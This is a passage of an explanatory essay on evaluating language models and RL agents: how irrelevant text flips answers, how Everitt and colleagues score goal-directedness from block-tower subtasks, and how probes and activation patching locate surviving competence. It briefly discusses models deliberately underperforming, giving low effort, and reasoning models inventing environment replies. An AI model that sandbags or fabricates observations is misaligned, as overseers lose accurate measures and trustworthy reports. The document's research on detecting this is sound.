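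|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 40% | −50 |
| C | 60% | 65% | +5 |
| D | 30% | 75% | +45 |
| E | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| **Average** | **56%** | **56%** | **0** |

The clutter cost is zero, although the model has lost most of its ability to answer question B. Zhang and colleagues use two further measures to reveal such changes. If $\Delta_i$ is the change on question $i$ and there are $N$ questions, then

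$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

In the example, this is (0 + 50 + 5 + 45 + 0)/5 = 20 points. The second measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average drop among the worst-affected questions. Zhang and colleagues use the worst 10%. With only five questions, one could use the worst 20%, which is question B alone, with a drop of 50 points.

The researchers tested eight models, mostly with reasoning turned off, on up to 500 questions from each benchmark. Gpt-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, was 78.0% and didn't change when they added made-up words. Yet its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points. The equivalent drop was 10.0 points for gpt-5.5, 26.2 for gpt-5.4 and 47.3 for Mistral Large 3. Gpt-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models that ran without reasoning.

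#### Separating flips from chance

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly both with and without the irrelevant text, and a tester runs it 20 times each way, the two measured rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Picking out the questions with the largest drops exaggerates the apparent effect of the added text.

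Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing two imaginary conditions from the same set of bare answers and computing the same measures. They then subtracted this estimate from the original results. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the worst tenth of questions appeared to drop by 20.6 points, of which 10.6 were noise. They also used half the runs to select the worst questions and the other half to measure the drop. This gave a drop of 12.0 points for gpt-5.5, with an interval from 5.8 to 18.4, so noise alone does not explain the effect.

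Noise can also inflate simpler measures. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) defines a distraction rate as the share of questions a model answers correctly without context but incorrectly when irrelevant text is added. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly with or without the text, and is tested once in each condition, the expected distraction rate is 30% even though the text has no effect. The measure also ignores wrong answers that become correct, so it can't show whether gains offset losses.

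#### Which questions flip

Irrelevant text affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model's performance across questions were uncorrelated on average with those in another's (r = 0.00). Noise doesn't explain this, because two halves of the same model's runs agreed well (r = 0.73 on average). A tester therefore can't use one model to predict which questions will be affected in another. Performance tended to change more on questions where a model was already uncertain, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether it would do better or worse.

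The effect also depended on the kind of filler. Zhang and colleagues also tried random tokens, web pages, and earlier questions and answers. The changes that different fillers caused in gpt-5.4 were only moderately correlated on MMLU-Pro (r = 0.37). Even ten tokens of made-up words changed some answers, and the questions affected by ten tokens were mostly different from those affected by 10,000.

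The effect of irrelevant text matters when someone infers a model's preference from a single question. Suppose a model answers a question correctly when it appears alone, but switches to another answer when the prompt includes a reason to choose it. The reason may have caused the switch, but any other text of that length might have done the same. This could happen even if irrelevant text lowers accuracy only slightly on average, because the question could be one of the few where the answer changes.

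Letting a model reason usually made its answers more stable. Asking gpt-4.1 to work step by step reduced its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Gpt-5.4 improved sharply between no reasoning and low effort, but not between medium and high effort. Lee and colleagues, however, found that more reasoning led to worse results in their noisier prompts. The type of filler may explain the conflict, since a misleading document gives a model more chances to go wrong the longer it reasons, while made-up words give it nothing to reason about.

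### Training against distraction

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes training that appears to have caused the problem and then reduced it. To teach the model to use long inputs, Yandex trained it on questions that it could answer from documents in the prompt. Its scores on standard long-context tests rose, but it came to rely too heavily on whatever documents it received.

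Yandex measured this with factual questions. In one condition, the model saw four example questions with answers and then the test question. In the other, the examples came with supporting documents, and the test question came with related documents that didn't contain its answer. Adding the documents cut the model's score by 30–40% in relative terms. After Yandex added examples with irrelevant documents to the training data, the loss was 10%. Yandex doesn't report the underlying scores, but a model that scored 60% without the documents would have scored 36–42% with them before this training and 54% after it.

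The model probably failed earlier because it had learned that the answer is always in the documents, much as a robot trained with one object on the table can learn to grasp whatever is there. Standard long-context tests couldn't reveal this habit if their documents always contained the answer. The model's failure wouldn't have shown that it lacked the facts or preferred wrong answers.

Lee and colleagues report that prompting, ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer all failed to make models robust to irrelevant text. Rewarding a model for identifying the helpful information during its reasoning worked better. General training can make models less robust. Zhang and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B scored 20 points higher than the base version on a broad test, but its worst-tail degradation was 40.7 points, compared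 with 24.5 for the base version. A more capable model therefore still needs to be tested with irrelevant text.

### A test recipe

A tester who wants to know whether a model's answer to a bare question carries over to a longer prompt could proceed as follows:

1. *Pair the items.* Use the same questions in every condition, with the same wording, answer format and reasoning setting. Keep the question and any evidence in the same relative positions, or vary their positions equally in all conditions.
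2. *Match the length.* Compare the bare question with blank space, ordinary prose and decoys, each with the same number of tokens. The loss with blank space estimates the effect of length, and any further loss with prose or decoys comes from their content.
3. *Grade the decoys.* Start with unrelated text, then use text on the same topic, records in the same format and finally records with similar names. Change one kind of similarity at a time where possible.
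4. *Check that each question still has one answer.* Show the target and its closest decoys to a person, or to the model in a very short prompt. If neither can tell which is right, rewrite the item.
5. *Repeat the runs.* For example, run each bare question 20 times and run it twice with each of ten different fillers. One filler isn't enough, because another may affect different questions.
6. *Record more than correctness.* Save the length of the reasoning and any record the model cites. Count refusals and badly formatted answers separately, since they can look like a loss of ability. In separate runs, ask the model to recite the evidence.
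7. *Report flips beside averages.* Give the average change, the instability and the worst-tail degradation, each with an estimate of the noise. Measure the worst questions again with new runs.

With 200 questions, the average change will be accurate to within about 2 points if the measured changes vary between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. Estimating the change for a single question requires far more runs of that question. With 20 runs in each condition and a success rate near 50%, the 95% interval for the change extends about 31 points to either side. With 100 runs in each condition, it extends about 14 points.

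To test for a preference, the tester can then replace some of the neutral text with text of the same length and format that favours a rival answer, and measure how much accuracy drops on the same questions. If the argument relies on a single question, the model should answer it reliably with several different neutral texts before the tester attributes a wrong answer to the rival text.

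## Judging a model's motivation from subtasks it does alone

A language model may do a step well when the prompt asks for nothing else, but badly when the step is part of a larger job. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use this difference to measure goal-directedness, which they define as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If a model estimates a block's height carefully when that is its only task, but carelessly when it is building a tower, they describe it as insufficiently motivated. This conclusion depends on the same premise as the usual inference about mazes, that a model still has an ability it showed in isolation when it has other things to do.

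### The formula

A measure based only on task performance would give a weak model a low score even if it did its best. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare each model with what a model of its own ability could achieve:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{model}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{ceiling}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}, \qquad \bar{R}_{\text{ceiling}} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_c} \bar{R}_{\pi}$$

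Each $\bar{R}$ is a return, or total reward on the task, averaged over many attempts. The model's average return is $\bar{R}_{\text{model}}$, and $\bar{R}_{\text{random}}$ is the average return of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. Here $c$ is the model's level of the relevant capabilities, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of all policies $\pi$ with that level. The ceiling is the highest average return of any policy in that set, which is what the model would get if it used those capabilities fully.

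A score of 1 means the model reaches its ceiling, and 0 means it does no better than random. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the model can do. Everitt and colleagues can measure the model's return and the random return by running the task, but they can't observe the ceiling, so they predict it from subtasks the model does separately.

### Building towers from blocks

The tasks take place in a text-based world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model reasons in words and then gives one command, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another. Each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The prompt states that repeated measurements help and are unlimited.

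Measuring a 9 cm block and an 8 cm block once each puts them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. Averaging four measurements of each block reduces this to about 5%.

| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks it also does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower it can from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Work out from known heights how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing possible divisions, calculating the height of the lower tower, picking the best division from a list |
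| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers | The three above, plus building specified towers |
| Combined | Do the same with unknown heights | All five |

In Plan and Execute, each command has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt. A published transcript of the separate building test shows the same settings, so the predicted ceiling should already allow for these disturbances.

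The simulation for Information Gathering works like this:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's real attempts, along with the return it earned.
2. For each block, draw one of the errors that the model made when estimating heights was its only task, and add it to the true height.
3. Pick the two blocks that look tallest by these estimates.
4. Add up their true heights. This gives one sample of the ceiling.
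5. Add up the true heights of two blocks picked at random. This gives one sample of the random return.
6. Repeat 10,000 times and average.

For example, suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.0 and 7.5 cm high and the errors drawn are +0.1, −0.4 and +0.3 cm. The estimates are then 9.1, 7.6 and 7.8 cm, so the simulated model stacks the first and third blocks. Its tower is 16.5 cm high, although 17.0 cm was possible. The ceiling therefore accounts for the model's measuring errors.

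The simulation for the Combined task chains all five subtasks. After estimating the heights, it samples how many divisions to consider, based on how many the model listed, and picks that many at random. It adds a calculation error to each and takes the one that looks best. It then moves some blocks to the wrong tower, as often as the model did when picking from a list and when building. Picking divisions at random may put the ceiling too low, because the model might list the most balanced divisions first.

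### What the models did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model did every task and subtask with 30 random seeds for each number of blocks. They left out attempts that the model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This mostly affected the smaller models and may have made their results look better. They also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies.

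Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task were too small to be certain. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task.

Taking fewer measurements is sometimes sensible, because a model building a tower only needs to know which blocks are tallest. In one published attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then measured the two that looked tallest three more times each. It averaged 2.5 measurements per block and built the best possible tower. But Everitt and colleagues point out that most models took fewer measurements and did not arrange the blocks optimally.

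Other published attempts show that a low return can have different causes. In a Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, remarked that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. This looks like low effort, although people with goal neglect can also state a rule without acting on it. In another Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Flash estimated its three blocks at 6, 8 and 6 cm. The best division was clearly the 8 cm block against the other two, but the model stacked the 8 cm block with one of the others, a mistake that more measurements wouldn't have fixed.

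In a Plan and Execute task, Gemini 1.5 Flash planned to stack block b on block c and leave block a alone. A random disturbance left it holding b, so a single command would have completed the plan. Instead, it put b down, picked up a and stacked it on c. Saving effort can't explain this mistake, because the wrong tower took more commands than the right one. This attempt doesn't show how common such failures were, but each one would lower a model's goal-directedness score.

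Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the building step about as well within Plan and Execute as they did alone. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers alone but did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, so they scored lower. Everitt and colleagues suggest that models may be less impatient when a subtask comes at the end. This could explain why the first two models did well, but not why the GPT models built less well than they did alone.

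#### Encouragement

If low motivation causes the shortfall, encouragement might reduce it. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. In Information Gathering, encouragement improved its results and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. But the encouraged model was still far from its predicted ceiling. This gap is hard to reconcile with its goal-directedness score of close to 1, unless most of the shortfall occurred with five blocks.

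In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry with ten messages and five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Telling a model that its task was meaningless or futile reliably reduced its effort and performance, as judged by another model, and made its answers shorter. Messages meant to motivate, such as a promise of $1,000, had mixed effects.

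One would expect this if the models were already trying nearly as hard as they could. But a model might also take "there is no point in trying hard" as permission to write less, while a promise of money doesn't tell it what to do differently. The limited effect of encouragement is therefore only weak evidence that something other than motivation holds the models back.

### The check on length

Long inputs can lower accuracy by themselves, so Everitt and colleagues checked in an appendix whether length explained the loss. They asked a model to estimate the height of each block in turn, all in one conversation, and then to build the tower or towers. By then the conversation was at least as long as in the ordinary task and had a similar form. If length were the whole cause, models should have done just as badly in this stepped version.

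The models generally did better, and often about as well as the separate subtasks predicted. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in long conversations in the Combined task with four or more blocks. It also did worse in Information Gathering with three blocks, though those results varied a lot. Everitt and colleagues conclude that conversation length isn't the full explanation, which is reasonable for the models and tasks they checked.

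This check covered only Gemini models, and only on Information Gathering and the Combined task, so it provides no evidence about why GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers less well within Plan and Execute.

The stepped version also removes other difficulties. In the ordinary task, the model has to track which blocks it has measured, decide when to stop measuring, and return to its plan after each reply. The stepped version handles most of this for it. The ordinary task also lets the model start building at any time, so building may displace measuring, much as reading a color word can displace naming the color of its ink. The stepped version asks for building only after the measuring is finished. It also has the model settle on one estimate per block, which leaves a clean list of heights in the conversation instead of scattered readings.

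Any of these changes could help a fully motivated model that had trouble combining the steps, so the improvement in the stepped version is consistent with both low motivation and interference between subtasks.

### When interference lowers the ceiling

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that random actions earn an average return of 12, the separate subtasks predict a ceiling of 16, and the model actually earns 14.8. Its score is

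$$\frac{14.8-12}{16-12} = \frac{2.8}{4} = 0.70.$$

Now suppose that doing the subtasks together causes interference, so even a model making full use of its abilities would earn only 15.2. The same behaviour then gives

$$\frac{14.8-12}{15.2-12} = \frac{2.8}{3.2} = 0.875.$$

Of the 1.2 points by which the model falls short of 16, interference accounts for 0.8 and motivation for at most 0.4. More generally, if interference removes a share $k$ of the distance between the random return and the predicted ceiling, then

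$$\text{GD}_{\text{measured}} = (1-k)\,\text{GD}_{\text{corrected}}.$$

In the example, $k$ is 0.8/4 = 0.2. If $k$ were 0.3, the true ceiling would be 14.8 and the corrected score would be 1. A model that fully uses its abilities could therefore have a measured score of 0.70 if interference is strong enough.

The formula can also distort comparisons between models. If two models both make full use of their abilities, but interference lowers performance by 5% of the range for the first and 30% for the second, they would score 0.95 and 0.70. A tester would wrongly conclude that the first model was much more motivated.

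A tester can use the stepped version to correct part of this error. If the model earned 15.6 there, using that as the ceiling would give a score of 2.8/3.6, or about 0.78. This corrects for the effect of length but not for the difficulty of organising the subtasks, because stepping removes that difficulty. The ceiling may also need to be corrected upward, since a longer task may give a model more time to notice its mistakes. In that case, the true ceiling is higher than the subtasks predict, and the score is too high.

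### Assumptions and replies

Everitt and colleagues note that their method assumes, among other things, that the model understands how the subtasks fit together. If it doesn't, poor planning will look like low motivation. They read the models' logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. But in the three tasks with two towers, the prompt needed a hint that the first division a model thought of might not be the best. A model may also know that it should measure before building and still fail to keep the steps organised.

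They also assume that goal-directedness is a stable property of a model, and therefore that scores on tasks with clear subtasks are informative about other tasks. In support, they report that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar when they counted how many measurements a model took when height estimation was its only task, and when they tested whether it would rebuild a tower that kept falling. There were exceptions among the Gemini models. This consistency is good evidence that the scores reflect a lasting property of each model. But on the four main tasks, that property could be susceptibility to interference rather than motivation. The other two tests are better evidence of motivation, because persistence with a single simple task depends less on combining skills.

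Another assumption is that small subtasks need less goal-directedness than large tasks. Everitt and colleagues argue that if this were false, the models would have scored 1, or length would have explained the loss. But the subtasks could also interfere with one another in ways unrelated to length, which this argument doesn't consider.

They also acknowledge that they measure directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A low score could then reflect a competing goal rather than a general lack of motivation.

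One could reply that the definition doesn't mention causes. If goal-directedness means only how fully a model uses the abilities it shows on isolated subtasks, then a model that loses an ability through interference is less goal-directed. That use of the term is consistent, and the score would still help predict how well the model does on larger tasks, but a low score wouldn't justify calling the model unwilling or impatient.

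### Criticisms

Thomas Kwa, in the forum post *GDM paper*, thinks the measure could help detect models that deliberately underperform, but objects that the best models in the study already scored over 95%. At that level, the measure can't show whether a later model is more goal-directed. Scores that high also leave little shortfall to explain, and a small amount of interference would account for all of it. He adds that the method works only when a task divides cleanly into subtasks and one can calculate the overall result from them. A commenter asks how this is possible for Information Gathering, which seems to have only one subtask. The simulation handles this by drawing a separate estimation error for every block.

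Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept that the method could in theory separate goals from capabilities. They object more broadly that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because the result depends on how finely one specifies the goal. In the block tasks, a model might aim for the tallest possible tower or for a reasonably tall one without much delay. A model that measures each block only once pursues the first goal poorly but may pursue the second very well. The prompt asks for the tallest tower, so this objection is weaker when the question is only how well the model does what it was asked.

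### Skills that fail in combination

Short questions are a useful comparison because impatience is unlikely to explain a failure on them. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that combine a commonsense choice with one piece of arithmetic. One question lists a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and asks how many items go in a cabinet for electrical goods. The answer is five. Separate questions test each step alone. One asks which items are electrical, and the other names the electrical items and asks how many there are. All three questions are about the same length.

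Across 61 models, median accuracy was above 85% on each step. The models typically solved both steps separately in nearly 75% of cases, but their median accuracy on the combined question was only 42%, a loss that people did not show. We can calculate a rough equivalent of the goal-directedness score by treating the share of questions with both steps correct as the ceiling and setting the random score to zero.

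| | Both steps correct separately | Combined question correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 73.3% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.9% | 60.6% | 0.68 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 66.1% | 35.6% | 0.54 |
| People | 78.9% | 82.8% | 1.05 |

Alazraki and colleagues attribute the loss to how models process mixed questions, although by this calculation Phi-4 Mini would seem to lack motivation to count garden tools. Such questions seem to be rare in training data, and the models tended to activate neurons associated with arithmetic alone. The researchers also found little or no loss on two older tests in which both steps were of the same kind. A general lack of motivation should have lowered those results too. These models are weaker than the best current ones, so newer systems may not show a loss of the same size.

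*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports a related kind of interference. A model was more likely to fail when it had to combine two concepts that overlapped more in its internal representations. The interference depends on which skills a task requires, so a check that varies only conversation length could miss it.

### Results on newer models

There seems to be no direct replication of the block tasks on newer models, but two studies test related ideas. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model, find its way through grids written as text. When it needed a key to open a door and reach its goal, it succeeded every time, so adding a necessary subtask doesn't always reduce performance. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key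 in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key, yet it reached the goal 98.9% of the time. The key evidently distracted the model without replacing its goal, and testing each subtask alone wouldn't reveal this interference.

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on simulated banking tasks. They scored each model on skills such as planning, choosing actions and recovering from errors, then compared its overall score with one predicted from seven standard benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 scored 8.0 points above its prediction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.7 points below. The ranking of these gaps was fairly stable across different sets of tasks.

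These predictions come from a statistical model fitted to other developers' models, not from an assumption that each ability carries over intact. If combining skills lowers every model's score by 10 points, the predictions already include that loss, and the gaps do average close to zero. This is an advantage over a simulated ceiling, but a model with unusually strong interference between skills will still score below its prediction. Fifteen models are also few for fitting a prediction from seven benchmarks, and the prediction reduced the average error only from 5.9 points to 4.5. Guo and colleagues describe the gaps as differences in how models use their capabilities, and don't attribute them to motivation.

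### Finding where the loss occurs

A tester who wants to explain a shortfall in the block tasks could add other versions of the larger task. One version gives the model several measurements of every block at the start. If the model still builds a poor tower, too little measuring can't be the only problem. Another keeps the ordinary task but requires at least four measurements of each block. If the model complies and builds a good tower, it can combine the steps when told how much to measure, and it would count as capable by Shah and colleagues' standard.

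The remaining version asks the model, just before it builds, how many times it has measured each block. This reminds the model of the step without encouraging it or telling it to measure more. If the model then takes more measurements, it had probably lost track of that step. If it correctly reports one measurement per block and builds anyway, low motivation or a competing goal, such as finishing quickly, becomes more likely. It might also have judged one measurement to be enough, so the tester should ask how confident it is in the order of the heights.

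## Looking for the competence inside the network

A model can misreport what it noticed, and a maze agent can't answer questions. When behaviour fits several explanations, researchers can look at the numbers inside the network to find out what happened to the information about the target. The information may be missing, it may be there but have little effect on the choice, or the network may use it for something other than reaching the target.

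Such evidence could also rule out the one failure that none of the seven maze conditions can detect, in which only yellow objects stop the network from registering red ones.

### Probes and replacements

A network processes an input in layers, and the numbers that each layer passes on are its activations. Researchers can study these by training a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict a fact about the scene, such as where the red line is, from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new scenes, the activations contain that information. But the network may not use it, or the probe may have learned to work it out from other information. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies a box-pushing agent, therefore compares its probes with a baseline. Some of the probes also receive the activations for only one square of the board,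 which gives them less information to work with.

When a probe fails to find information, the network may still hold it in a form the probe can't detect, or may have held it earlier. Arghal and colleagues probed the small reasoning model they had tested in text grids and recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model encoded this map non-linearly, so a simple linear probe might have missed much of it. Before the model reasoned, its activations held more information about the layout and about moves several steps ahead. Afterwards they mostly held information about the next move. A tester who probed only after the reasoning might conclude that the model no longer represented the goal, when it had already used the goal's location to pick a move.

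Goals may be harder to read from a network than locations. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier failed, and they argue that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways. This is a good reason to be wary of looking for a goal in the raw weights. It is less of a problem for a probe that reads a single network's activations, because the probe doesn't have to work across networks that store the same thing differently.

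Activation replacement tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and let the network finish. If the output changes, the copied activations affect it. The meaning of the change depends on where in the network they copy activations, since those near the end may already contain the decision.

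### Irrelevant text and the capital of Germany

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues used these methods in *The Intrusion Pathway* to study why irrelevant text makes language models less accurate. They ran each question once alone and once with text in front of it, keeping the question, the correct answer and the model the same. Any difference inside the network must therefore come from the added text.

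A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers recorded how different opening texts changed the logit of "Berlin" after the words "The capital of Germany is".

| Text placed first | Change in Berlin's logit |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
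| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

If the other logits stay the same, changing the logit for "Berlin" by $\Delta$ multiplies its odds by $e^{\Delta}$. A model that gave "Berlin" a 90% chance would give it 75% after a change of −1.1 and 47% after −2.3. The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit almost as much as a false statement about the capital did.

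The shift in the correct answer's logit tends to exaggerate the harm done by an irrelevant sentence, because the other logits shift too. If every logit fell by the same amount, the probabilities wouldn't change. Across many facts, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the correct answer's logit by an average of 1.45 in Llama 3.1 8B, but the answer's lead over its strongest competitor shrank by only 0.28. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same kind of sentence raised the correct answer's logit by about 0.5.

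#### What stayed intact

As a model processes the word "Germany", its layers add information associated with Germany. The researchers measured how strongly these additions favoured words linked to the question's subject over words linked to a different subject. Irrelevant text left this measure essentially unchanged, so the model is unlikely to have simply missed the subject. However, the word lists left out the correct answer, so the test shows only that information about Germany survived, not that the model still had "Berlin" available.

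The model also seemed to process the text selectively. Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next word. The researchers picked out a group of heads that attend to the answer when the preceding text states it. These heads gave 19–27% of their attention to a stated answer but only about 1% to unrelated filler.

#### Where support for the answer weakened

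The researchers then searched for "intrusion heads", which attend to irrelevant text and contribute less to the correct answer when that text is present. This loss of support is expected, since they chose the heads partly for it. To find where it came from, they divided each head's output into a part from the irrelevant text and a part from everything else. The first part promoted words such as "computers" and had almost no effect on "Berlin". Most of the loss was in the second part, so the heads were drawing less support from the question itself.

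This fits the idea that the information is present but has less effect. However, the loss in the summed direct contributions of 20 heads varied greatly, from 2.95 in GPT-2 XL to 0.06 in Llama. Much of the loss also disappeared when the researchers compared irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same length. Some of it may therefore come from having any text before the question, which is consistent with the finding that length alone can lower accuracy.

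### Two ways to recover the answer

The researchers tried to undo the damage on four tests of arithmetic and reading. If $C$ is a model's accuracy without irrelevant text, $D$ its accuracy with it, and $E$ its accuracy after the repair, then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E - D}{C - D}.$$

One repair stopped about ten intrusion heads from attending to the context when predicting each word, which recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. The other replaced the whole state at the last position with the state from a run without the irrelevant text, which recovered 97.6%.

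For example, Llama correctly answered 68% of questions in a reading test from two supporting passages, but only 18% after eight unneeded paragraphs were added. Blocking the heads raised accuracy to 47%, recovering 29 of the 50 lost percentage points (58%). Replacing the state raised it to 62%, recovering 44 points (88%).

#### Why 97.6% is weak evidence

The replacement brings in work that the distracted run didn't do, so the higher figure may overstate how much of the competence survived. In three of the four models, the researchers copied the clean run's state at layer 30 of 32. By then the clean run had done nearly all its processing and had probably determined the next word. They also repeated the copy for every word the model wrote. Even if the irrelevant text had completely ruined a network's own processing, the network could still give the right answer this way.

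Results at different depths are consistent with this concern. When irrelevant text had lowered the correct answer's logit, restoring the outputs of the first third of the layers at the last position recovered at most 22% of the loss. The middle third recovered 25–74%, and the last third 69–115%. Recovery could increase with depth because later states carry more of the finished answer or because most of the interference happens late, and these figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

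The copied state may not account for the whole improvement. In a test that scored only the first token of the answer, Llama 3.1 70B got 57.8% right without irrelevant text, 40.8% with it and 65.6% after the replacement. Copying a finished answer can't explain why the model did better after the replacement than it did without irrelevant text. The researchers suggest that the last layers combined the restored state with useful information from other positions. That would be some evidence that information survived in the distracted run, but it wouldn't justify attributing all of the recovered accuracy to that run.

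It would help to add a simple control that copies the final state from a clean run on a *different* question. If the model then answered that other question, the state must have carried the answer.

#### What blocking the heads shows

Blocking some heads from attending to the irrelevant text is better evidence of surviving competence because it adds nothing from a clean run. The other heads could still attend to that text, yet the model recovered many of the correct answers it had lost, so it must already have had most of what it needed to produce them. But blocking those heads also removes part of the clutter's influence, so the repaired model has an easier task than the original model did.

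The benefit was also uneven. In the reading test, blocking the heads left Llama's accuracy at 44% with four added paragraphs but helped greatly with eight. For a test on medical abstracts, the paper reports 63% recovery in its main results and 45% in an appendix that compares all the repairs under the same conditions. The lower figure would reduce the overall average from 57% to about 52%.

The link to the capital-city experiment is even less certain. Blocking ten such heads in Llama raised the correct answer's logit on factual questions by only about 0.01. So small an effect seems unlikely to explain a gain of 29 percentage points on the reading test, so the heads may do something different in longer tasks.

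All of the models are small or old by current standards. The main results come from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, and some of the internal analysis includes GPT-2 XL from 2019. These were base models, not trained to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. The researchers tried the replacement on models of up to 72 billion parameters, but that repair is the least informative about competence. The same heads may not matter in a current reasoning model, which can also recheck its answer.

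### CoinRun's value estimates

The agents trained on CoinRun output a value estimate as well as a policy. The estimate predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current position. Training uses it to adjust the policy, but the agent doesn't use it to choose moves.

Langosco and colleagues compared value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. If the estimates reflected a goal of getting the coin, they should have been higher when a coin was visible.

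The network may still have detected the coin but given it no weight in the estimate, since the end wall predicted the reward just as well in training. The researchers also made maps of the pixels where a slight change would alter the estimate most. These highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, so the coin's pixels may have had some influence. A probe for the coin's position could test whether the network detected a coin in the middle of a level.

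The value estimate is also an unreliable guide to what the policy pursues, even though its purpose is to predict reward. In the test with the permeable end wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, yet the agent always continued through the wall. An agent seeking the positions with the highest value estimates would have stayed by the wall or gone back to it.

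### A network that sometimes ignores cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence about an ignored target. It examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes with cheese somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

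The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the fork to the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when it was further from the fork in a straight line, even after adjusting for walking distance.

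Inability to reach the cheese doesn't explain the agent's choices well. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier forum post on the project, describes one maze where the agent detoured four squares for cheese near the corner, and another where it wouldn't detour two squares for cheese further from the corner.

#### Finding the cheese in the activations

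About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that marked the cheese's location. To test them, they replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the network's most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

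This replacement is more informative than the one that recovered 97.6% of lost accuracy, because the activations came from a maze with different walls and could hardly supply a ready-made route through the current one. The 11% means that either the channels carry something besides the cheese's location or copying disturbs the network a little. The 40% probably understates how much the network relies on the cheese's location, because two locations can require the same move at a fork.

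The network could also be steered without a second maze. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value often sent the agent towards the corresponding place. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

#### When the agent passes the cheese by

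The channels followed the cheese as Mini and colleagues moved it around a maze, including to places far from the corner. The agent tends to ignore cheese in those places, but the paper doesn't report how often the channels mark the cheese in mazes where the agent ignores it.

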